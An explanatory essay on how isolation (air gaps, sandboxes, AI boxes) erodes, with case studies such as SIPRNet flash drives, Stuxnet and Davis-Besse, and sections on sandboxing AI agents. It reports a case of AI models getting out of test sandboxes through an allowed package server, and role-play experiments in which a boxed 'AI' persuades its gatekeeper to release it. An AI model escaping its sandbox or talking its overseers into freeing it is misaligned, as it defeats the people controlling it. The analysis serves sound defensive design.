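# How isolation erodes when it gets in the way of useful work

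## What counts as isolation, and what counts as its erosion

In computer security, isolation means preventing a system from exchanging data with other systems, or limiting the exchange to routes specified in advance. Operators isolate the computers that run power plants and military networks to keep intruders out. Developers isolate programs they do not trust, which now include AI models, to keep problems in those programs from affecting other systems. An isolated system's isolation policy is the rule that specifies what it may exchange and with which systems.

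An isolated machine cannot download a security update or send its results to the office next door, and sooner or later somebody needs it to. People then make small exceptions, such as a cable for the maintenance contractor or an extra rule in the firewall (the filter that decides which network traffic may pass). Isolation erodes as these exceptions accumulate, and after some years a system that is isolated on paper may have many connections to the outside. Recognising erosion takes care because the common kinds of isolation block quite different things.

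### Air gaps, sandboxes and boxes

An air gap isolates two systems by leaving no network connection between them. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives two conditions: the systems have no physical connection, and data crosses between them only by hand, under human control. Its example is a person carrying a disk across a room from computer A to computer B. An air gap therefore stops anything that has to travel by itself, such as an attack over the network or a program inside that tries to send data out, but it does not stop what the person carries.

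The word "physically" seems to leave out radio connections. In 2022 Ben Wilson suggested adding "or wirelessly" to the definition for a working group on certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes his drafts. A working Wi-Fi link would fail Shirey's second condition anyway, because nobody moves the data by hand, but a machine with a dormant Wi-Fi card is harder to classify. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term in a more demanding sense in its entry for *logical perimeter*. It requires a person with the proper authority to reliably review what comes out of the system, so a courier who carries a disk without looking at its contents does not provide an air gap.

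A sandbox instead uses software to limit which files, programs and networks the code inside it can reach. NIST's *Sandbox* gives the example of the Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page and usually could not access the user's files or network. AI companies use sandboxes for AI agents, which are models that use tools, such as a command line or browser, over many steps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation.

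Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code, warns in its documentation that a sandboxed agent with any network access can still leak whatever it can read. It adds that the user's prompts and the files Claude reads are sent to Anthropic, or to another provider the user has chosen, with or without a sandbox. A sandbox is also much easier to open than an air gap. Somebody has to run a cable to connect an air-gapped machine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that one line in a configuration file turns on the network in Codex, the company's coding agent.

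AI boxes are mostly a proposal, not an existing product. LessWrong, a discussion site with a long interest in AI risk, defines boxing as isolating a powerful AI from the world except for limited communication with a human liaison. The AI is usually one that could outthink the people containing it. The box is meant to stop the AI from acting on the world directly, but the channel to the liaison has to stay open for the AI to be useful.

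Few working systems are entirely closed, so most isolation policies include an allowlist, a list of the only destinations or actions permitted. NIST's definition of *whitelist*, the older name, gives hosts, email addresses, port numbers and applications as examples of entries. The advantage of an allowlist over a list of forbidden things is that it blocks even what its author did not think of. Its length is a poor guide to its strictness. In Codex, an empty list permits no outside destination, while a list containing only an asterisk permits every public host that no other rule denies.

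Least privilege is the principle that a program or user gets only the permissions that the task needs. NIST's *least privilege* applies it both to people and to the processes that act on their behalf. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates its absence with the card game Solitaire. The game needs a window to draw in, input from the player and perhaps one file for a saved game. On the common operating systems of 2003, though, it ran with all the powers of the person who started it, so it could have read that person's email. Least privilege would have prevented that without cutting the computer off from anything. Applying it to old equipment takes work, however. New Zealand's NCSC notes in *Least Privilege* (2025) that many legacy systems need access to a broad range of addresses and ports before they will work with modern applications.

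### Boundaries and approval prompts

An air gap or a sandbox is a boundary that makes an action impossible unless the boundary itself has a flaw. An approval prompt leaves the action possible, but a person must allow it before the program takes it. The idea dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* used "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access to an object, so that human judgment has a chance to intervene.

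Codex lets the user set isolation and approval separately. The sandbox mode limits what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. With a read-only sandbox and prompts turned off, the agent can only read files and never asks to do more. With full access and prompts turned off, the agent has no restrictions and never asks, a setting that OpenAI labels dangerous. In the usual setting for a project under version control (where earlier versions of files can be restored), the agent freely edits files and runs commands inside the project folder, but asks before it edits anything outside the folder or uses the network.

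In that usual setting, the agent cannot cross the boundary on its own, but the user can let it through by approving a prompt with a keystroke. How much protection this gives depends on how closely the user reads the request. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the inattention that sets in when requests come too often. Claude Code at first relied on prompts for writing files, running commands and using the network. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic later added a sandbox enforced by the operating system and now relies on controls of this kind to set the hard limit. Codex users can also pass eligible requests to a reviewer agent. Approval then depends on another model's judgment, so calling it human approval is a little misleading.

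### One entry on the list, the whole internet behind it

So far "reach" has meant direct contact, but a program can also affect things through the services it contacts. This has troubled computer scientists since at least 1973, when Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure it would not pass the data to the program's owner. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would ensure this. Lampson judged it "quite impractical" because it forbids even routine requests to the operating system, some of which can leak information. Lampson replaced it with a rule called transitivity, under which any program that the confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The data's safety then depends on which programs the customer trusts, and Lampson thought it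 hard to write an operating system that deserved that trust.

The modern terms for this distinction, permission and authority, come from Miller and Shapiro. A program's permissions are what it may do to the things it can access directly, while its authority includes every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a certain file and Bob may not, but Alice may talk to Bob and sends him copies. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission. Alan Karp gave a more everyday example in a mailing-list thread that Nicol (2026) began under the title *Permity*. A visitor to a website has no permission to open the file that holds the home page, but the web server does, and it shows the contents to anyone who asks.

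Transitive reach is what a program can affect indirectly, through the services it may contact. A small example shows how far it can differ from the allowlist. A sandbox may contact one machine, a package server, which supplies the ready-made software components that programmers install. The package server may contact the internet, because that is where new packages come from. Write D(x) for the set of destinations that x may contact directly:

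D(sandbox) = {package server}

D(package server) = {every host on the internet}

The sandbox's allowlist has one entry, the package server. If the server only supplies packages, a program in the sandbox can obtain them through it but cannot choose any other destination. If the server has a flaw that lets the program make it send any request to any address, the sandbox's worst-case reach becomes D(sandbox) together with D(package server), even though the allowlist has not changed. That reach is the package server plus the whole internet.

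The true reach lies somewhere between those two sets, but the map of permissions alone cannot show where because, as Miller and Shapiro point out, it gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". To narrow the "maybe", an analyst has to know how the server behaves or change what it can contact. If the server's outbound rules allow only three package registries, the worst case shrinks from the whole internet to four destinations (the server and the three registries), unless one of the registries has a flaw of its own. *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (GitLab, 2026) recommends this restriction. GitLab has an interest in the subject because it sells software-development tools, but the reasoning follows from the map. A similar case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of their test sandboxes through a package server that OpenAI had installed partly to reduce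 direct contact with outside sites.

### The gap between policy and reach

The gap in a system's isolation is everything the running system can reach, directly or through intermediaries, that its isolation policy does not permit it to reach. This gap can arise in five ways, which differ in who makes the opening and why.

An exception is an opening that someone with authority has approved. For example, outside testers who want internet access for an evaluation of an OpenAI model have to request it, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would review how it assesses such requests. A workaround is an unapproved opening that a user makes to get work done. For example, an engineer might connect a sealed workstation to a mobile phone for ten minutes to download a driver.

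A configuration error is an opening in the isolation that nobody intended. One would be easy to make in Codex, whose documentation describes separate settings for turning on network access and enforcing the allowlist. Enforcement is off by default, so a user who writes an allowlist but turns on only network access gives the agent unrestricted outbound access.

In an escape, the contained system breaches the isolation itself. The remaining way out is persuasion, in which the system talks its gatekeeper into releasing it. LessWrong summarises role-play experiments in which one person played the AI and another the gatekeeper, over text chat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ran five, and Justin Corwin ran 26. Both often persuaded the gatekeeper to release them, but not always. This is thin evidence, since the players were human and Yudkowsky's transcripts remain private. It does show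 that a gatekeeper with strong reasons to refuse will sometimes agree.

In the strict sense, erosion is the growth of exceptions and workarounds until the system reaches far more than its policy permits. Escapes and configuration errors are excluded because they have different remedies. Stronger barriers help prevent escapes, and audits find many configuration errors, but neither does much to stop someone who can open the system and has a deadline to meet. That person opens it because it is more useful open, and the same reason will keep coming up.

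An approved exception still counts as part of a gap, even though approval appears to make it policy. The person who approves it normally looks at one request, such as opening a port for a contractor until Friday. The general rule stays unchanged, and people keep relying on it. After forty such approvals, the system has forty openings, and quite possibly nobody has considered them together.

These categories overlap. An AI that persuades its keeper to give it a network connection, by truthfully describing how much more it could do with one, has received something very like an approved exception. Escapes often use access that somebody granted for ordinary work, as in the case of the package server.

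### Hard cases

A technician who carries a required update to an air-gapped machine on a USB stick is using the air gap as intended under Shirey's definition, since a person moves the data by hand. If the policy provides for such transfers, the technician complies with it, however dangerous the stick may be. If the policy forbids removable media, the transfer is an exception if someone approved it and a workaround if no one did. The transfer is more doubtful under NIST's stricter sense, which requires a reliable review of output. The same requirement makes sense for input, and a technician who has no means of inspecting the update cannot meet it.

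A firewall rule that nobody remembers is part of the gap if the policy does not provide for it. It is erosion if someone added it as an exception for a project that ended years ago, but not if someone mistyped an address. Often no record shows which happened. The evidence for erosion is therefore weaker than the evidence for a gap, which an auditor can measure from the present state of the network.

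When an organisation redesigns a system to connect it on purpose, it rewrites the policy, so the permitted reach grows along with the actual reach and the gap between them is zero. On the strict definition nothing has eroded, even though the isolation has gone. That is right if someone weighed the connection as a whole and accepted the risk, but too lenient if the new policy only authorises what years of exceptions had already done. Counting gaps alone would make the second case look like an improvement, so one also has to look at the total reach.

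An attacker may later break into a service that the sandbox is allowed to contact. The sandbox's allowlist and permissions stay the same, but as Karp put it in the mailing-list thread, authority changes when the service changes its behaviour. The break-in is an escape if the contained program did it, and an ordinary intrusion that happens to expose the sandbox if an outsider did. Neither is erosion, because nobody loosened the sandbox to get work done. Whether a gap existed before the break-in depends on how the policy was worded. There was no gap if the policy said the program "may contact the package server". If it said the program "must not be able to reach the internet", it was uncertain whether the sandbox met the policy from the day the server went on the allowlist.

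## How separated networks came to be connected

Since the mid-1990s the US military has run a private internet for secret material, called the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, or SIPRNet. *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), the written testimony of two senior Pentagon officials, reports that by 2011 it connected about 2,000 sites and had 400,000 to 500,000 Defense Department users. Encryption keeps its traffic separate from everyone else's, and users need a security clearance. But users also wanted files and software from ordinary networks, and they had to share their own work with allies who had no access. So they carried data across by hand, and from 2008 to 2011 the Pentagon banned, permitted and banned again various ways of doing it. SIPRNet is unusually well documented because officials had to explain most of these changes in public.

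### Flash drives and discs

In 2008 someone at a base in the Middle East plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop. The program on the drive, later known as agent.btz, copied itself onto a network of Central Command, the headquarters for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and spread through classified and unclassified systems. Two years later the deputy secretary of defense gave the first official account in *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010), which called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever and blamed a foreign intelligence agency.

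The person who plugged the drive in was apparently just doing their job. Somebody had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to *Lynn* (Garamone, 2010), an official report of a talk Lynn gave in New York. This was ordinary in the war zones. Many officers wore flash drives loaded with crucial information on lanyards around their necks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked* (November 2008). Officers also relied on the drives to download combat imagery and share after-action reports, according to a Washington Post article quoted in emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks*.

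Carrying files across was accepted practice, but some people also used workarounds in the strict sense. Beemer (2008), a writer for the Army's information-security office, complained in the commentary *Cyber security can be gone in a flash* that soldiers frequently bypassed the protections on government-issued drives to save a few seconds, and that some people plugged in their own drives. Beemer thought the personal drives had helped let the malicious code in.

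Strategic Command, which oversaw the defence of military networks, banned flash drives across the department in November 2008, and officers in the field protested. Shachtman (2010) reports in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* that cleaning up the worm took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month. According to an Air Force page, F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator drone virus*, the worm spread to hundreds of thousands of machines. That figure is probably rough, given that Chilton could not get a count of all the computers on the network. An operator who cannot list the computers on a network is also unlikely to know which of them somebody has connected to something else.

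Some of those who worked on the clean-up were reluctant to say that foreign spies were behind the worm. One officer told Shachtman that months of forensic work had never made its origin clear. Agent.btz was a variant of an older worm that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk, and Shachtman wondered why an intelligence service would launch such a weak attack. Lynn replied that the worm was tied to a foreign service and declined to say more. The sceptics' version is more worrying for anyone who relies on isolation. If the worm was mediocre, it got into the military's secret network almost entirely because people habitually carried drives back and forth.

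The ban lasted fifteen months. On 12 February 2010, Strategic Command issued an order that allowed flash drives again under certain conditions (Garamone, 2010, *Military eases thumb drive, flash media bans*). The work had to be essential to a mission, the government had to have bought and inventoried the drive, and each command had to name an authority to approve its use. Units in Afghanistan and Iraq came first, and received kits of hardware and software for scanning the drives. Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, Strategic Command's deputy commander, said that people had trained themselves to move information in other ways and that some commanders might not want the drives back. The Army kept its own ban for the time being, and so did the Air Force (Hoggatt, 2010, *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network*).

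By then the next breach had already happened. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq whom the Army tried under the name Bradley, had been copying military reports from SIPRNet to rewritable compact discs. In *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, Manning (2013) told the court that the discs began as back-ups for when the slow and unreliable network connection failed. On 8 January 2010 she put one in a trouser pocket, took it to her quarters, copied its contents to a personal laptop and returned it at the start of her next shift. She sent the reports to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, on 3 February, nine days before Strategic Command relaxed its ban. Relaxing the ban therefore did not make this first disclosure possible, because the disclosure came earlier and used compact discs, which the ban did not cover.

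Nobody had closed a second opening, the recordable disc. Joshua Ehresman, a warrant officer responsible for the section's intelligence products, testified for the defence that analysts had permission to burn discs and commonly did. The files were too big to email, the section had to hand them to Iraqi counterparts, and its computers crashed constantly. Downloading a single item could take anything from 20 minutes to five hours, so nobody wanted to do it twice. Ehresman recalled no rules on what an analyst could copy from SIPRNet to a disc. (The transcript, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *United States vs. PFC Bradley E. Manning* (2013), is an unofficial draft.) Manning also used a disc to bring a compression program to a SIPRNet machine after downloading it from the internet on the unclassified network, which is roughly the route agent.btz had taken on a flash drive. Manning plainly broke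 the rules by taking the secret reports home, but not, at least in that unit, by making the disc.

*Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012) records a March 2011 hearing at which members of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs asked who had allowed this. "We took a risk," said Thomas Ferguson, one of the two officials who gave the written testimony. Many agencies inside the United States had closed their computers' media ports a decade or more earlier, but the Defense Department left them open in the war zones so that troops could quickly move information between security levels and from American systems to those of allies. At the time of the leak, software that could monitor for unusual copying ran on about 40 per cent of systems in the continental United States and on none in the war zones, where Ferguson described the computers as "cobbled together".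 The State Department had made a similar decision when it put the diplomatic cables that Manning also leaked on SIPRNet, at the request of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which paid for the work.

After WikiLeaks began publishing, the department went further than it had in 2008. eWeek reported that a memo of 28 November 2010 said every classified computer would lose the ability to write to removable media, and described this as a temporary technical solution. By the hearing, less than four months later, about 88 per cent of the computers had lost it. The other 12 per cent kept it "for operational reasons", mostly in deployed areas, and under strict controls such as designated kiosks that took two people to operate. Takai and Ferguson gave no count of machines, but if SIPRNet had only one computer for every four users, 12 per cent would be at least 12,000.

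Whether this counts as erosion depends on the starting point. Compared with the memo, isolation had weakened considerably within months. But with twelve thousand supervised machines, the network was still much less open than before the leak, when an analyst in Iraq could burn anything visible on it to a disc and nobody was watching. The Pentagon had tightened SIPRNet's isolation after the leak, then stopped where further tightening would have interfered with work.

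Removable media were involved again in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor in Hawaii, took a large collection of secret documents and gave them to journalists. Officials told reporters that June that he had used a thumb drive. The agency barred most of its staff from using thumb drives but made exceptions. Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, a job that routinely involves moving files between machines, and exempting administrators from such a ban leaves out the people who can copy the most from the network.

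### Malware built to be carried

The worm Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in June 2010, was built to reach control systems that had no connection to the internet, at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. It travelled on USB drives, and a flaw in Windows let it run as soon as somebody viewed a drive's contents. It could also hide in the project files that engineers use to program Siemens industrial controllers. Once it found the right controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. Symantec's researchers later traced the infections they had recorded to five organisations with a presence in Iran, which suggests that the attackers infected companies likely to have business at the plant and waited for somebody to carry the worm inside.

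As far as anyone outside Iran knows, nobody had loosened the rules at Natanz. If the plant's policy allowed engineers to carry in new control programs by hand, its isolation had not eroded. But like the route into SIPRNet, this one existed because the work required it, since a plant that accepted nothing from outside could not be reprogrammed or repaired.

Attackers seem to cross air gaps through the data transfers that operators themselves need, without using the leaks through sound, heat, light or radio noise that researchers have demonstrated in laboratories. In 2021 ESET, a Slovak security company, reviewed the publicly known malware for air-gapped networks and counted 17 families over about 15 years, all of which crossed on USB drives. The count could have missed a stealthier channel because it covers only malware that somebody caught and described, but it fits the military cases.

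### A telephone line behind the firewall

Unlike a courier, a cable can carry data between networks at any time without anyone present, including data that nobody meant to send. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft database software, spread round the world within minutes and reached Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio. The station's firewall would have stopped it, but a software contractor had a leased telephone line that connected its own network to the company's business network behind the firewall. The worm infected the contractor's network and spread over the line to the business network, then to the plant's network, where it reached a server that lacked a security update Microsoft had released six months earlier.

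The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the results in a notice to other plants that August. Operators lost the display that summarises the reactor's safety readings for nearly five hours, and the plant's process computer for about six. Nobody was in danger, because the reactor had been shut down since early 2002 for unrelated repairs and the analogue instruments behind the display kept working. Some of the company's network staff knew about the contractor's line and others did not. Somebody had presumably agreed to it as an exception when the contractor needed it, but not everyone who relied on the firewall knew that traffic could go round it.

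Sean McGurk, who directed the cybersecurity and communications centre at the US Department of Homeland Security, gave evidence that Davis-Besse was not an exception. On 25 May 2011, he told a House subcommittee that in hundreds of private-sector vulnerability assessments, his colleagues had never found a company's operations network separate from its business network. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and up to 250 in extreme cases. Byres (2011), in *#1 ICS and SCADA Security Myth*, quotes the remarks and gives their place in the recording of the hearing.

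"Never once" is a strong result even from a modest number of visits. Suppose that a share p of all companies really did keep the two networks separate, and that inspectors visited n of them at random. The chance of finding no separate network at all would be

(1 − p)^n

With n = 200, the smallest number that "hundreds" could mean, and p = 1.5 per cent, this comes to about 5 per cent. So if the visits had been random, one could be fairly confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of companies had a true separation. But they were not random, and the companies that the department assessed may have been more worried or more connected than the rest. The average of 11 connections is harder to interpret, because McGurk did not say how many ran through a firewall that admitted only a little traffic and how many were wide open.

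### Remote support, production data and old rules

Most of these connections begin with a reasonable request. When a plant stops, the operator loses money every hour, and the person who can fix it may work for the equipment's manufacturer several time zones away. In *SCADA Security's Air Gap Fairy Tale*, Byres (2011) guessed that if remote access would get the plant running sooner, the expert would be let in somehow 99 per cent of the time. The number is rhetorical, but few plant managers would dispute that the expert would usually be let in. *Air Gap or Not, Why ICS/SCADA Networks Are at Risk*, a 2016 trade-press column in SecurityWeek, warns of temporary connections for an integrator (a firm that assembles and sets up control systems) that stay open after the job. It adds that employees who need remote access and have no secure way to get it may resort to "creative alternatives".

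Managers also want data to come out of the plant. A sales office that knows what the factory made this morning can promise deliveries, and a planner who can see stocks and machine schedules can order parts in time. Manufacturers of control equipment encourage this. Byres noticed that companies whose security notices recommended an air gap were also selling "total plant integration", which connects the software that runs the business to the software that runs the machines. A company that buys such a package has decided to connect the plant, often at board level and with a budget, so this is strictly a change of policy rather than erosion. But the seller can offer figures for output and savings, while the losses from an attack that the old separation would have prevented are much harder to estimate.

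Each of these arrangements usually leaves a line or two in a firewall's rule set, and people rarely go back to delete them. An administrator who removes an old rule may break something that a colleague still uses, while one who leaves it alone will probably never hear about it. Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, measured what such rule sets look like in 2004. He took the configurations of 37 corporate firewalls, checked each for a fixed list of well-known errors, such as letting risky services in from outside, and compared the number of errors with a simple measure of complexity:

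complexity = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2

Objects are the named machines and groups of machines that the rules refer to, and i is the number of networks that the firewall joins. The last term therefore counts the pairs of networks between which traffic could pass. A firewall with 100 rules, 200 objects and four networks scores 100 + 200 + 6 = 306. Configurations with higher scores had more errors. Wool repeated the study in 2010 with a larger sample and a second manufacturer's firewalls, and found the same relation.

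This would be expected if exceptions pile up until nobody understands the whole, but it does not prove that they do, because large companies have both complicated networks and more opportunities for mistakes. Wool also could not separate forgotten exceptions from typing errors. Doing so would require several years of a firewall's history, including the requests behind each change.

Some industrial equipment can be reached directly from the public internet. In 2025, SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found hundreds of control-room dashboards for US water utilities online. Remote access lets an operator check the pumps from home instead of driving to the pumping station at night, which is a considerable help to a small utility with few staff. It also attracts attackers, and the US government has warned that hackers linked to Iran are manipulating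 industrial controllers and the supervisory software above them to cause disruption. Scans like Censys's give only a minimum for the size of the problem, because they count only systems that respond from the public internet and miss every connection between a plant and its own offices, the kind that McGurk's inspectors kept finding.

### Is the air gap a myth?

Eric Byres, a Canadian control engineer, drew the most sweeping conclusion. He holds that true air gaps do not exist in industrial control, apart from trivial devices such as a home thermostat and perhaps a few very dangerous ones, and that companies should stop relying on them. Byres was chief technology officer of Byres Security, which sold a firewall for industrial networks, and a customer who believes in air gaps has less reason to buy one. This conflict of interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but not to dismiss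 it.

A plant needs corrected control logic from its engineers, security updates from software companies, and recipes from the laboratory that improve the product. Refusing all of these would make the plant worse and in some respects less safe. If the company removes the network cable, somebody will bring them in on a flash drive or a laptop. Byres argues that this is a loss for the company, because it could have monitored the cable but has no comparable way to watch what people carry. His example is Manning, who walked out with 251,287 documents on a disc. Sending them over the network to a personal computer would have left a far more visible trace. Meanwhile, managers who believe the plant is isolated neglect its other defences. Byres therefore wants companies to manage the transfer of data rather than try to prevent it.

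Some manufacturers had reached the same view. In June 2011 a Siemens security notice still told customers to protect a controller with the measures it listed or with an air gap. That month the company's director of industrial security services told an audience to forget "the myth of the air gap". Siemens removed the air gap advice from its notices a few months later.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an air gap. Byres counts a flash drive as a connection, so for him a plant that receives updates by hand has no air gap. Shirey's definition expects people to carry data across, so by that definition the plant has one. If a flash drive counts, the claim that "all control systems are connected to the outside world in some fashion" is true but weaker than it sounds, because the connection may be a technician with a drive twice a year. McGurk's figures do not depend on the definition,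 because they concern actual links between networks. They show that many companies had no air gap even in Shirey's sense, though they could have had one.

Paul Ferguson, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, gave the best reply in the comments under Byres's article. He granted that air gaps were often unworkable and never perfect, but argued that a real physical separation still removes most of the threats and that it is "disingenuous" to say nobody can build one. Another commenter agreed that a gap reduces, but never eliminates, what an attacker can reach.

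The cases above give some support to each of them. Slammer needed a live connection, so it could not have reached a plant that received its software by courier. Agent.btz crossed the gap but then had trouble sending anything back. As Shachtman points out, SIPRNet had only very limited links to the public internet, so whoever wrote the worm might never have learned that it was inside, and the officers who investigated could not establish that any information had left. Even an imperfect gap seems to have given considerable protection there. On the other hand, the worm was a common one with a very low risk rating. A gap that people cross every day with unscanned drives does not keep out even ordinary malware, let alone Stuxnet.

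Byres's remaining point, that the belief in isolation does harm of its own, is harder to judge. Lynn admitted that before 2008 the Pentagon had not thought its classified networks could be penetrated, and the monitoring software was missing from the places where people carried the most data. That looks like complacency, although Thomas Ferguson said the machines in the war zones were too varied for the software to be installed quickly. Even Byres made an exception for places where a mistake would be terrible, writing in Communications of the ACM that he understood the control systems of nuclear reactors to be truly air-gapped. Neither he nor Paul Ferguson gave infection rates for plants with and without a gap, and without those it is hard to say how much protection a company loses by connecting a plant.

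## Why people with work to do get round a restriction

An Army security writer said soldiers bypassed the protections on their flash drives to save a few seconds. Since the late 1990s researchers have asked office workers and hospital staff about similar habits, and the answers suggest that a few seconds matter a good deal when they recur all day. Most of this research is about passwords and logins, which do not isolate anything, but the people studied are in much the same position as an engineer behind an air gap, because a rule takes time from the job they are paid to do to prevent something most of them will never see happen.

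### Passwords and the compliance budget

Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 answers to a web questionnaire for *Users Are Not the Enemy*, about half of them from one technology company. They then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm. Half of the questionnaire's respondents said they wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may be well above half.

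Many blamed the password rules. One employee said he wrote his password down because he had to choose a new one every month. Half of the respondents used related passwords, such as name1, name2 and name3, to satisfy the rules with something they could remember. But similar passwords are easy to confuse, so people wrote those down as well. The company wanted frequent changes to limit the damage from a stolen password, but the changes made passwords easier to steal because they led people to write them down.

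Effort was part of the trouble, but people also resisted password rules that did not fit how they worked, whether the rules were too strict or too loose. The technology company issued individual passwords to people who worked in groups, and they shared them. The construction firm's policy was to have one password for a whole department, and staff objected strongly to using it for personal information such as email, which they wanted better protected.

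Adams and Sasse also describe a "vicious circle" in which the security department discovers that people are breaking the rules, concludes that they are careless and brings in stricter rules. The stricter rules take more effort to follow, so people break them more often.

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the burden of complying against the benefits they saw for themselves and the company. Beautement and colleagues argue that people will put only so much effort into complying before compliance falls away, and they call that amount the compliance budget.

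*Human Factors* (Sasse and Rashid, 2019), a chapter of a reference work on computer security, explains what uses up the budget. Staff regard some tasks, such as sending a customer a quotation, as their real job. Other tasks only protect the organisation's ability to keep going. Security is one of these, and it competes for time and patience with the others, including safety rules and diversity training. As these demands add up over the day, people become more likely to skip one.

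This implies that a new security rule can weaken isolation even when the isolation policy hasn't changed, which a security department could easily miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee will put up with 20 minutes of security tasks a day. Logging in takes 12 minutes, and scanning files before they go to an isolated machine takes 6. A new reporting rule that takes 5 minutes brings the total to 23, so the employee drops something, quite possibly the scan.

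Seventeen interviews are not many, but *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found that people broke policies because they saw security as conflicting with productive work. A more serious weakness is that the reasons people give in interviews may be excuses. The theory can also be hard to disprove, since one can say of anybody who breaks a rule that their budget must have run out. Sasse and Rashid recommend timing each security task and agreeing with managers beforehand how much time staff can spare. Companies that did this could check whether people start to skip tasks near the agreed limit.

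### Cups over the sensors

Hospital staff have a stronger reason than most people to get round a restriction, because a delay can harm a patient. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, followed clinicians on their rounds and spoke to 19 security experts and IT managers. They found people getting round the login rules in many hospitals. Whole units shared a password that was taped to the device it unlocked. Staff wrote the code for an emergency supply room on its door so that no colleague would have to stand outside trying to remember it.

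At one hospital, sensors logged clinicians out when they walked away from a computer, and the clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors. At another, the most junior member of the team had the job of pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to keep the computers from locking. A physician at a clinic had to log in again whenever the dictation system had been idle for five minutes. Each login took a minute, and the physician estimated that they took up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day.

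Some of the systems made it impossible to both do the job and obey the rules. Nurses at one hospital had to record to the minute when a patient entered the operating theatre, which was two minutes' walk from the computer. On paper, they had written down the current time plus two minutes, but the electronic system rejected times in the future. So they stayed logged in with the patient's file open, switched off the monitor, and left the computer unattended while they wheeled the patient to the theatre. They then came back to enter the time.

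The workarounds did harm too. Doctors ordered medicines for the wrong patient because a colleague had left another patient's record open on the screen, and a technician used a physician's code to create fake reports. So the login rules guarded against real dangers, even though staff had good reasons to get round them.

Koppel and colleagues conclude that workarounds are "the norm", but they don't report how many staff used them or how often. They also took some cases from medical discussion lists and earlier publications, where people tend to report the striking ones. Their evidence is better for explaining why workarounds happen than for estimating how common they are. It also shows how a workaround can come to look like an approved exception. Hospitals often taught workarounds as correct practice, so a new nurse might not know that they broke a rule.

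### When ignoring the rule is rational

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so. Security experts tend to recommend anything that reduces a risk. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted them to count the user's time as well, and to give advice only if

cost of following it < Δp × H

where H is the harm that a victim suffers and Δp is how much the advice reduces the yearly chance of becoming one. His main example is phishing, in which a fake website collects people's passwords. About 0.37 per cent of users fell victim each year. If each victim spent 10 hours sorting out the mess, the average user lost

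0.0037 × 10 hours × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year

Experts advised people to check web addresses for signs of a fake. Doing this for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Even if it stopped every phishing attack, it would take 164 times as much time as it saved. Herley valued the time of the 180 million American adults online at twice the minimum wage, so an hour from each of them is worth $2.6 billion.

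He thought the experts had gone wrong by describing the worst case. A victim loses 1/p times as much as the average user, where p is the share of users who fall victim, so a phishing victim loses about 270 times as much. Users had noticed that ignoring the advice usually did them no harm. Many also stood to lose little money even if they fell victim, because American banks generally refunded it.

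Herley did not claim that the advice was useless, and he noted that nobody should read the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies. His method is also difficult to apply to isolated systems, because the number of victims depends on the defences already in place. If a power station has had no intrusions in ten years, the air gap may have prevented them, or it may have made no difference.

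The harm is also larger. Ten wasted hours justify very little effort, but if a breach would cost $10 million, reducing its yearly chance by only 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 a year. By Herley's own test, an isolation policy can justify a good deal of inconvenience. But the test includes the burdens and benefits for everybody, and a team that wants to open a connection may consider only its own.

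In an example with invented numbers, a team wants an exception that would save it $5,000 a year. The exception adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $10 million loss. The team would bear 2 per cent of that loss through its own budget.

Expected loss to the organisation: 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000

Team's share of that loss: 0.02 × $10,000 = $200

Team's result: $5,000 − $200 = $4,800 gain

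Organisation's result: $5,000 − $10,000 = $5,000 loss

The organisation loses $5,000 even after counting the team's saving. If the team considers only its own figures, it will open the connection. The table shows how changes would affect that decision.

| Change | Yearly result for the team | Yearly result for the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +$4,800 | −$5,000 |
| The added risk turns out to be ten times as high | +$3,000 | −$95,000 |
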